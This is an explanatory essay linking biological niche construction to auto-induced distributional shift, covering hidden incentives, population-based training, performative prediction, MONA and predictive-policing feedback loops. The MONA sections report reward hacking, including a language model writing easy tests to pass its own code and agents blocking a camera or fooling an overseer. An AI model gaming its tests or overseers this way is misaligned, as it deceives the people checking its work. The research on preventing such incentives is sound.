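# Auto-induced distributional shift in AI systems compared with human niche construction

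## What are niche construction and auto-induced distributional shift?

Niche construction is a term from evolutionary biology, and auto-induced distributional shift is a term from machine learning. Both refer to a loop in which something changes its surroundings, and the changed surroundings then shape what it becomes. A beaver is a simple example of the first, and a news website is a simple example of the second.

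When a beaver dams a stream, the water backs up into a pond, which changes the flow of nutrients, the plants along the banks and the mix of species living there. Beavers born beside the pond face different conditions from those beside a running stream, so different traits help them do well. According to Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, the dam alters selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. Some of those traits may have nothing to do with building dams.

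Suppose a program chooses the top article on a news website, and the publisher scores it on how well it predicts what people will click. If the program often picks inflammatory stories, readers with extreme views stay and moderate readers leave, while those who remain may come to like these stories more. The program's next version then learns from the clicks of this changed audience. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which introduced the term, builds much of its discussion around this example.

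### How organisms change the selection that acts on them

Members of a species differ in how well they survive and reproduce, which biologists call *fitness*. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment, such as cold, drought or a predator, that makes some members fitter than others. Natural selection occurs when these differences are genetic, so that the genes of the fitter members become more common over the generations.

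Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their own environment and so change the selection that acts on them. The technical definition in *Niche Construction Theory* (Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues, 2013) also includes changes that organisms make to the niches of other species, and moves to a new habitat. Under Laland and colleagues' working test, the organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, and the modification must influence selection pressures on some population. Showing that the population then evolves in response requires separate evidence.

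The test does not require the organism to plan the change or benefit from it. Three species of snail in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow under the surface of limestone, and to reach the lichens they have to grind up and swallow the rock, which creates soil as a by-product. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, report an estimate that the snails wear down 0.7 to 1.1 metric tons of rock per hectare each year, enough to affect the whole desert ecosystem. Niche construction can also lower the fitness of the organism that does it, as when animals foul or deplete the place they live in.

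Biologists still disagree about whether niche construction should count as an evolutionary process alongside natural selection. Both sides accept that selection on a lineage that constructs its niche depends partly on the lineage's own past, as the 2026 paper *Through Time and Across Traits* notes in discussing explanations of human evolution.

A change in the environment must last or recur to affect evolution. Weather and other animals may destroy a spider's web every day, but the spider rebuilds it, so a web is almost always there to influence selection. Earthworms make lasting changes. Their burrows and mucus keep the soil moist, which lets an animal with what Fogarty (2024), in *Niche Construction*, calls an "ostensibly aquatic physiology" live on land. Later generations of worms hatch into soil that earlier ones have worked. The altered environment that one generation leaves to the next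 is called *ecological inheritance*. A beaver pond is another example, since the dam, lake and lodge can all outlive the beavers that made them.

Humans do most of their niche construction through practices they learn from each other, which is called *cultural niche construction*. The standard example is dairy farming, which people learn rather than inherit genetically. Once a society kept cows, adults who could digest the lactose in milk had an advantage over those whom milk made sick, and the genes for lactose absorption spread. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, cite a comparative analysis of societies which found that the farming came before the genes. The response to a cultural change need not be genetic. Fogarty also counts cases of cultural niche construction in which one practice alters the conditions under which other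 practices spread.

Laland and Brown also distinguish two ways that changing the environment can affect selection. *Counteractive* niche construction cancels an earlier change. In their hypothetical example, an ancestral population meets great heat at some times and great cold at others. Without protection, it would undergo bouts of selection for bodies that tolerate one extreme or the other. With clothes, fires and caves, the temperatures people experience vary much less than the weather does, so this selection is weak. *Inceptive* niche construction changes the environment so that new selection begins. Building towns is an example. Measles, smallpox and typhoid thrive in dense populations with poor sanitation, so the first townspeople faced selection pressures quite unlike those on their African ancestors.

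The two labels describe how a change affects selection, not whether the change was good. Dairy farming, which gave people food, was also inceptive.

Behaviour does not always keep up with changes in the environment, and the resulting mismatch between behaviour and current selection pressures is called *adaptive lag*. Laland and Brown illustrate it with the human taste for salt, fat and sugar, which plausibly served people well when these foods were scarce. Modern food production has made them abundant for many of us, but the craving persists and sometimes leads to disease.

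### How a model learns from data

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by collecting records of past cases, the *training data*, and running a procedure that finds numbers to fit them. For the news website, each record might pair some facts about a reader with the article that the reader clicked. The model predicts the click from the facts, and a formula called the *loss* measures the error as a single number, which is higher when the prediction is worse. The procedure then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this many times.

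*Deployment* is when the publisher starts using the trained model with real readers. Readers' habits change and news gets old, so the publisher will periodically collect new records and fit the model again, which is called *retraining*.

Much of the theory behind this procedure assumes that each record is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. If it stays fixed, a model that does well on enough past records should also do well on future ones. A deployed recommender can violate this assumption because what it shows users today partly determines what they click tomorrow.

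### Two forms of shift, and who causes it

*Distributional shift* is a change over time in the statistical distribution of the data a model receives. If *x* is the facts about a reader and *y* is the article the reader clicks, the distribution can change in two ways. In *covariate shift*, the mix of readers changes, which is a change in P(*x*). In *concept shift*, a given kind of reader comes to want different things, which changes P(*y*|*x*), the probability that a reader described by *x* clicks each article.

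Suppose moderates and partisans each make half of the visits to a site. Moderates click inflammatory and sober stories equally often, while partisans click the inflammatory story nine times in ten. A model that always predicts the most likely click for each visitor will be right about 50% of the time with moderates and 90% with partisans, or 70% overall. If the site leads with inflammatory stories until moderates make only one visit in ten, covariate shift raises the unchanged model's accuracy to 86% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90%). If the moderates all stay, but daily exposure changes them until they click the inflammatory story eight times in ten, concept shift raises accuracy to 85%.

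A publisher who looks only at the accuracy figure sees nearly the same gain in both cases and could easily conclude in either case that the model is better.

Both mechanisms have some support outside the arithmetic, though its strength is uneven. For covariate shift, Krueger and colleagues point to self-selection, in which an outlet that publishes inflammatory material can attract readers with extreme views and alienate the rest. For concept shift, they point to the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate afterwards. The experiment they cite measured belief, and they presume that more belief also brings more interest and more clicks.

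*Auto-induced distributional shift*, or ADS, is distributional shift caused by the algorithm's own predictions or actions. Krueger and colleagues describe a crash-prediction algorithm trained on summer data. Its data shift when winter brings snowy roads, but this is not ADS because the algorithm did not cause the snow.

Krueger and colleagues' example of good ADS is an algorithm that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works well, drivers brake or swerve, and the collisions it predicted do not happen. The resulting change in the crash data fully meets the definition of ADS, and it is the reason for installing the device. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this case from the news website by whether the change serves the goal that people had in mind. The alert system was meant to reduce collisions, so the change serves its goal. The news recommender was meant to predict the interests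 of its existing readers, and driving some of them away does not serve that goal.

The criterion is sensible, but it depends on a goal that may not appear in the loss. Nobody at the news site specified that the system should predict clicks without changing who is clicking. Krueger and colleagues call the gap between the performance metric and "what we really meant" a specification problem, and they think scoring every possible side effect in advance is intractable in real-world settings.

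### Proxies, correction and three yardsticks

Clicks are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the purpose it stands for. The publisher presumably wants readers to find articles worth their time, which is harder to count than clicks. A proxy does no harm as long as it rises and falls with the purpose. With ADS, however, a system may score well on a proxy because it has changed the world that the proxy measures, without serving the purpose. If retraining then reinforces the changed state, nothing in the training pushes the system out of it. Such a state is a *self-reinforcing proxy optimum*. In the invented example, the site with few moderates left would be one if retraining kept the inflammatory story on top and the moderates never came back.

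*Correction* is a later change that reduces the harm a made environment does to those who live in it. Drains and water treatment, for example, came to towns long after the diseases they help prevent. The word is ambiguous because improvement can be measured in three ways, and a gain on one measure can come with a loss on another.

Biological fitness is measured by survival and offspring. Laland and Brown argue that human behaviour remains largely adaptive in modern surroundings, and their main evidence is the growth of the world's population. That is strong evidence of fitness, but it does not measure how well people live. They also describe a group of yam farmers in West Africa who cut clearings in the forest. Water collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in it, and malaria spread. A gene variant that protects against malaria when a person has one copy then became more common. Laland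 and Brown count this as a return to adaptiveness, and in their terms it is. But this selection works through illness and early death among those without the protection, and it leaves the mosquitoes in place. A child who inherits two copies of the variant has sickle-cell disease.

A model's measured performance is its loss or accuracy on whatever data it encounters. The collision alert shows how far this can diverge from human welfare. When a driver heeds a warning and avoids a crash, the log records a warning with no crash after it. A careless engineer would count that as a false alarm, and a model retrained on the log might learn that the situation had been safe all along. Something similar can happen in medicine. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had already been treating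 them more aggressively. If a hospital treated asthmatic patients less aggressively because of this prediction, it would remove the treatment that had kept their risk low.

Here, "correction" is measured against human welfare, which covers people's health and security and whether they get what they would want on reflection. Welfare is by far the hardest of the three standards to measure, so the other two often stand in for it. Retraining makes this substitution easy. If a recommender fits its altered audience better than last month's version did, its performance has improved, and its engineers may well say that it has corrected itself, but the site's readers may or may not be better off.

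Human history might help us understand auto-induced distributional shift, since people have long lived in environments they made themselves. Laland and Brown argue that people mostly build the world to suit themselves, and that when they don't, they usually repair the damage through cultural change, which works faster than genetic change. They add that such repairs are not inevitable. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, a 2023 paper on cultural evolution, considers both the benefits and the harms of leaving a human-made world to its own dynamics, and concludes that policy and intentional intervention are needed. Deployed learning systems now make part of the environment in which people read, shop and receive medical care. Does the human record give reason to expect that harm from these systems will be corrected, or that the systems will settle into self-reinforcing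 proxy optima?

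## When does a learner gain by changing its own inputs?

A recommender on the invented news site could raise its accuracy by driving moderate readers away. Whether training produces a recommender that does this depends on both the learning algorithm and the loss. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. A *hidden incentive* is present but not revealed.

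On the news site, the recommender has an incentive to drive moderates away because partisans are easier to predict. This incentive stays hidden if nothing in the training connects today's choice of article with next month's readership. If an engineer changes the training to include that connection, the incentive is revealed, but the recommender may still not pursue it. Working out which articles put moderates off could be too hard, or changing the tastes of the remaining readers might work better.

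A recommender may still change its readers by accident even if its incentive to change them is hidden. Krueger and colleagues don't want to give it an incentive to keep preferences fixed either, because it would then get in the way of people who change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

### Why a short-sighted learner misses the gain

On the news site, the loss is calculated only from clicks that readers have already made. It doesn't include an article's effect on who visits next week, so ordinary training cannot favour an article for that effect.

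The same can hold in *reinforcement learning*, where a program takes a series of actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Engineers usually train such a program to maximise a sum of rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the first reward counts and the learner is *myopic*. An action can change the data only from the next step onwards, so a truly myopic learner gains nothing by causing a shift. Retraining it may still change the publisher's audience, but only as a side effect.

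Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that setting the discount factor γ to 0, which looks like an easy way to hide the incentive, can fail even when the loss and the rewards are unchanged.

### How an outer loop can reveal the incentive

The algorithm they study most is *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and works like this:

1. Train the learners in parallel, each with its own settings, such as how far one update moves the model's numbers.
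2. After a fixed interval, score every learner.
3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their learned numbers and their settings.
4. Change everyone's settings slightly at random, and go back to training.

The ordinary training in step 1 is the *inner loop*, and the scoring, copying and perturbing form the *outer loop*. Suppose each learner runs its own copy of the news site, and one happens to drive away its moderates early in the interval. By the end, it has an easier audience and a higher score, so the outer loop replaces a learner that kept its moderates with a copy of this one. The outer loop has then selected for a change in the audience without measuring that change, even though the inner loop still doesn't account for future effects.

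This incentive is difficult to test for in a large system. If a recommender does not drive readers away, the incentive may be hidden, or the recommender may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any learner should act on the incentive if it is revealed.

In one test the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers, *y*₁ and *y*₂. Both are random with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for *y*₂, then *y*₁ will be exactly zero at the next step, when it would otherwise have had variance σ². A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² at the next step, so it lowers the total over the two steps if σ² is more than 0.25. Learners passed this test under ordinary training by keeping their predictions near zero. Under population-based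 training with a large population, they often predicted more than 0.5 for *y*₂.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

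Whatever the last move was, defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. If the learner has just defected, four rounds go as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ | −2 |
| Always cooperate | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The cooperator is behind the defector after one round, level after two and ahead from the third. A myopic learner should defect every time, so cooperation counts as failure in this test. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve the conditions it will face later.

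Learners with γ = 0 and no outer loop almost always passed. Population-based training with large populations often produced cooperators. Shorter intervals made failures more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to copy. Larger populations also increased failures because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop scored and copied learners after every step, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. The copy also earns ½, because it takes over a game in which the last move was cooperation, but the original defector now earns −½. If we continue the example with the same rewards, both defectors earn −½ in the next round, while the three remaining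 cooperators earn 0. The outer loop therefore starts to replace the defectors, and a few rounds later all five learners cooperate again. The outer loop scores only the current round, but a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, and its current score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues ran *Q-learning*, again with γ at 0 and with no outer loop, to test whether this correlation alone could mislead a learner. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the learner faced both rows of the reward table equally often, it would estimate 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and would defect. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, earning −½, and cooperates after cooperating, earning 0. The two estimates can then end up nearly equal.

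In 3 of 5 runs that differed only in their random seed, Q-learning cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set that included those five, it failed in 10 of 30 runs, and the failures persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. The set-up was rather artificial, because Krueger and colleagues fixed the starting state as cooperation and gave the learner an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −½. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner with γ at 0 can fail without any outer loop, but is poor evidence about how often that would happen in practice.

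### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and more loyal types are more likely to appear. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. The simulation then updates that type of reader by two fixed rules. Its loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article increases.

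The experiment used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the readership, and included 20 trials with and without an outer loop, using matched random seeds. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. It did not change their settings, so any difference came from the copying.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and their tastes changed faster and more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

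Greater accuracy can cause more shift in this simulation, because an accurate recommender keeps showing readers the same favourite topics. Comparing learners at the same accuracy is therefore more informative. Learners with an outer loop caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more shift only above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

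The simulation has auto-induced distributional shift built in. Its readers always become more interested in whatever the site puts on top, so every recommender changes their tastes. The experiment shows that an outer loop can increase the shift in such a world, but not that real readers respond like the simulated ones. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on assuming that the types of reader start out roughly equally common and that the mix of readers changes faster than their tastes.

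### Why swapping environments was not enough

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. With 100 learners and 100 copies of the environment, for example, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. In the game against a past self, a learner that cooperates therefore benefits the learner that takes its place. Population-based training copies learners according to their relative scores, so helping a rival makes a learner less likely to be copied.

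Context swapping brought failures in both small tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run.

Swapping failed in the recommender simulation. With the outer loop running, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the readers changed. Without the outer loop, it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the readership start out identical but become different over time, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next. Even if the method had worked, a real publisher would have trouble using it, since it requires many similar audiences that do not influence each other.

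### Finding and removing the incentive

Context swapping is meant to hide an incentive that still exists. Another approach is to remove the incentive by redesigning the objective, which first requires a way to find it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) find incentives using *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram has nodes for the system's decision, the quantity the system maximises and every other relevant variable. Arrows show which variables affect which.

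A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to score better. A recommender decides which posts to show, and its goal is clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram contains a path from the decision through the opinions to the goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that there can be no instrumental control incentive without such a path. If there is a path, at least one system that fits the diagram has the incentive, but others may not.

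The redesigned recommender's objective replaces real clicks with clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. If a post changes the user's opinions, the predicted clicks stay the same, so the change does not raise the learner's score. This goes further than myopia, because an outer loop that scored learners on the same predicted clicks would not favour those that change their users.

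The method relies on the preference model describing the user as they were before the recommender influenced them. If the engineers train it on clicks from people who have already read weeks of recommendations, its predictions will already reflect that influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The method may also keep giving users posts that suit their old tastes after those tastes have changed for good reasons.

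The analysis also requires engineers to know what causes what, and it does not measure how strong an incentive is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of path runs from its decision through the outcome to its goal.

### Scoring an action as if preferences had not moved

Replacing all real clicks with predictions is a drastic change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) cut only the path that runs through *delicate* state, meaning parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Their examples include political beliefs.

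In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns the 10 points. A *path-specific objective* instead scores each plan as if the person were still standing on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. The agent has no incentive to move the person, but it will still take the short way if they fall into the river for some other reason.

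For a recommender, engineers first estimate how users' preferences would have developed under some default, then score the recommender using those preferences instead of the real ones. The default might be a simulated recommender that picks articles at random, a rule for how preferences normally change, or the preferences users had at the start.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, using 100 random seeds. Each slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. The mix of readers changed about as fast as before, as Farquhar and colleagues intended. They considered it legitimate to win readers' loyalty through good service, so they did not block that path.

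Context swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift, but it later improved accuracy and left more drift by the end. Swapping weakens the incentive to cause drift but doesn't remove it, because each learner eventually returns to environments it has already altered. The environments also become less alike, so they can no longer be compared fairly.

Still, path-specific objectives only slowed the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, because the simulation makes people like whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. Their method is safe only for stable states, and they admit that stability is hard to prove. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change anyone could still do harm if the article that most interests a reader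 will also radicalise them.

This approach is also hard to apply in practice. Engineers need a causal model of the users and some measurement of their preferences. Beyond a single step, no experiment on real users can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so engineers have to rely on a simulation or an approximation. Someone also has to make an ethical judgment about which parts of a person's mind count as delicate.

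### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic training is poorly suited to the many useful tasks that take planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which is meant to keep the planning without the incentive to interfere. At each step, the agent maximises only that step's reward plus an approval score from an overseer, who judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this score before seeing how the action turns out.

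MONA is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. According to the paper's theorem, an ordinary reinforcement learner can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent only has an incentive to control the current state and the current step's reward and approval.

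In one experiment with MONA, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The model is rewarded for correct tests, however little of the problem they cover. It can therefore write easy tests to change the conditions under which its code is later scored. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to do this and scored well, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. Both results held across ten random seeds, although the researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

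MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. The model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers, and an agent can still try to fool the overseer about the current action. MONA agents will also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. The standard example is "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought the risks were still small enough to manage through monitoring.

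The approval must also not depend on results. In a simulated loan-review task, the hacking returned when researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen model finished the task.

The MONA theorem covers what the agent gains from its own objective, but not what happens when an engineer trains several MONA agents and keeps the ones with the best results over whole tasks. Krueger and colleagues' game suggests that this selection could bring the incentive back, since population-based training led its learners to invest in their own future even with γ at 0.

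*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. It used one of the original test environments, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the data released with the original work, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained using MONA with ideal approval never did. Heath replaced the ideal approval with models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs also had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

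That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly used a single random seed. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. He suggests testing content recommendation in future work, and expects the hard part to be finding an approval score that captures what users value. If an overseer approved articles because they seemed likely to get clicks, the score would again reward a proxy for what users value.

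## Where does a model settle when it is retrained on a world it has changed?

A model can change the world it predicts even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital cases. In one, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. This forecast is *self-fulfilling* because it helped cause the death. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, but staff respond by arranging preventive care and the patient stays at home. A forecast that helps prevent the outcome it predicts, as this one did, is *self-negating*.

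The hospital's records appear to confirm the forecast of death but contradict the forecast of readmission. If the hospital retrains both models on these records, the mortality model will keep predicting death for similar patients. The readmission model may start to rate such patients as safe, the same mistake a collision alert makes when retrained on its own log.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of what happens when such a loop runs for many rounds. They call a prediction performative when it changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). "I apologise" is a performative utterance, because saying it is how a person apologises.

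### Stable models and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from the same distribution whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace that single distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with adjustable numbers θ is in use. A bank with a strict credit model, for example, may see different applicants and defaults from a bank with a lenient one.

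A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

Here *Z* is a record and ℓ is the loss. The model appears twice in the formula because changing it changes both the predictions and the data engineers will use to score them.

Engineers can rarely minimise this quantity directly, since they don't know how people would respond to an untried model. Instead, they usually retrain. In the idealised version, *repeated risk minimisation*, they deploy a model, collect unlimited data under it, find the model with the lowest loss on those data, and deploy it. Each round treats the data distribution as fixed, although deploying the new model will change it.

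A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. The *performative optimum* can be a different model. It is the one with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

A café posts a forecast, θ, of how many people will come to its weekly quiz. People like a full room, so a higher forecast attracts more of them, and average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ. A higher forecast also attracts more teams that book ahead, which makes attendance steadier, with a variance of 30 − θ. The loss is half the squared error, so the best forecast for any fixed set of evenings is their average attendance. Retraining therefore means posting the latest average.

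The performative risk is then half the sum of the variance and the squared gap between the forecast and the average attendance. Starting from a forecast of 0, the café posts 10, then 15, then 17.5, and so on towards 20. Retraining does not reach the forecast in the last row.

| Forecast | Average attendance | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 65 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 22.5 |
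| 15 | 17.5 | 15 | 10.6 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 22 | 21 | 8 | 4.5 |

A forecast of 20 is stable because average attendance is then also 20. But the performative optimum is 22. That forecast is one person too high on average, which adds half a point to the risk, but it also makes attendance easier to predict, reducing the variance from 10 to 8 and the risk by a full point.

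A café that started by posting 22 would post 21 the next time, then 20.5, and drift back to 20. In the previous section's terms, ordinary retraining leaves the incentive to change the crowd hidden. An outer loop that compared many cafés by measured loss could reveal it, since a café posting 22 would have a lower loss than one posting 20.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. An engineer can check stability by retraining a model on the data it produced and seeing whether the model changes. To show that a model is optimal, the engineer has to know how well every other model would do on the data that it would itself produce.

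### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model under these conditions:

- The loss is *smooth*. Its slope, meaning how fast the loss changes as engineers adjust θ, changes by at most β when the model or a data point changes by one unit.
- The loss is *strongly convex*. Plotted against θ, it is a bowl that curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear lowest point.
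- The data are not too *sensitive* to the model. When θ changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, and ε is smaller than γ/β. The measure of movement is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. Because the loss is smooth, its slopes on the two sets of data differ by at most εβ. The loss also curves by at least γ, so its lowest points on the two sets of data are at most εβ/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to its lowest point. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round therefore brings the two models closer together, and repeated rounds bring them to the same place.

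In the café, β and γ are both 1, because the slope of half the squared error is the forecast minus the attendance. So ε has to be less than 1. Average attendance moves by 0.5 for each unit change in the forecast. The changing spread adds a little to ε, but for forecasts between 0 and 25, ε stays well below 1 if the distribution of attendance keeps roughly the same shape. Each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20.

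Now suppose the quiz becomes fashionable and average attendance is 10 + 1.2θ, with the variance held at 30 because the old formula would soon make it negative. The forecasts run 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing, though a real café's seating would eventually limit attendance. Each new forecast matches the average attendance under the previous one, then misses the next average by 20% more than the previous one did. Over these four forecasts, the risk rises from 65 to about 164. Mathematically, a stable forecast exists at −50 people, but retraining moves away from it.

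When a forecast negates itself, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more, and 1 if it is lower. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no model is stable because a tiny change in the forecast can flip the outcome. The best available forecast is ½, which is always off by ½. Drivers who all avoid a road because a traffic jam is predicted there could produce a similar pattern.

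Retraining may not converge if the loss has the wrong shape, even when the model's effect on the data is very weak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line in θ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The lowest point of a sloping line is at one end, so retraining swings between −1 and 1 from any starting point except 0, however small ε is. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met.

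Retraining can also succeed, however. They simulated a bank using a public credit dataset with 18,357 people. Applicants could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky, but these changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change. A simpler method, which adjusts the model by one small step per round instead of fully refitting it, also settled when the features were hard to change. None of the values tested met the condition in the theorem for that method, so the condition was stricter than necessary in this simulation.

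Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable models can be close to optimal. If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most *L* when a data point changes by one unit, every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every performative optimum. When people hardly respond to the model, ε is small, so the stable and optimal models are close together. When people respond more, the bound may be too loose to be useful. In the original café, if forecast and attendance can differ by as much as 25, *L* is 25 and the bound is about 25, but the actual gap is only 2.

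The theory also assumes that D(θ) depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. If that were true, a publisher who brought back an old recommender would immediately get the old audience back. But real readers who left a year ago may never return. An audience is therefore an ecological inheritance, like the beaver pond, because it can still reflect the effects of past recommenders.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

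Feedback can mislead a model even if it doesn't change the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers can only discover crimes where they patrol, so the records depend partly on earlier patrols. In the paper's mathematical model, patrols have no effect on crime itself.

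The model is an urn of coloured balls. There is one officer and there are two areas, with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Each day has two steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the area that matches its colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of that colour.

The long-run split of patrols is random, even when both areas have the same crime rate and should get equal patrols. The starting balls determine how likely each split is. With one ball of each colour at the start, an area's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. Collecting more records doesn't correct the split, because the area with more patrols keeps supplying more records.

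Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result more extreme. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. Ensign and colleagues aim to send patrols in proportion to crime, which would put 52.4% of them in B. When patrols are split evenly, 52.4% of new records do come from B. But adding these records to the data increases B's share of patrols, and once B has 60% of the patrols, it produces 62.3% of the new records. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of patrols, so B eventually gets every patrol.

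Patrolling only B is a self-reinforcing proxy optimum. The records are a proxy for crime, and once they all come from B, they perfectly match the decision to patrol only B. This leaves people in A without patrols, even though A has nearly as much crime as B.

Residents of both areas also report crimes, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues prove that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. They tested this with data on Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier simulation. The area with the most records had 609 past incidents, 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen area. Yet daily drug crime, as estimated from public health data on drug use, was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area as in the second.

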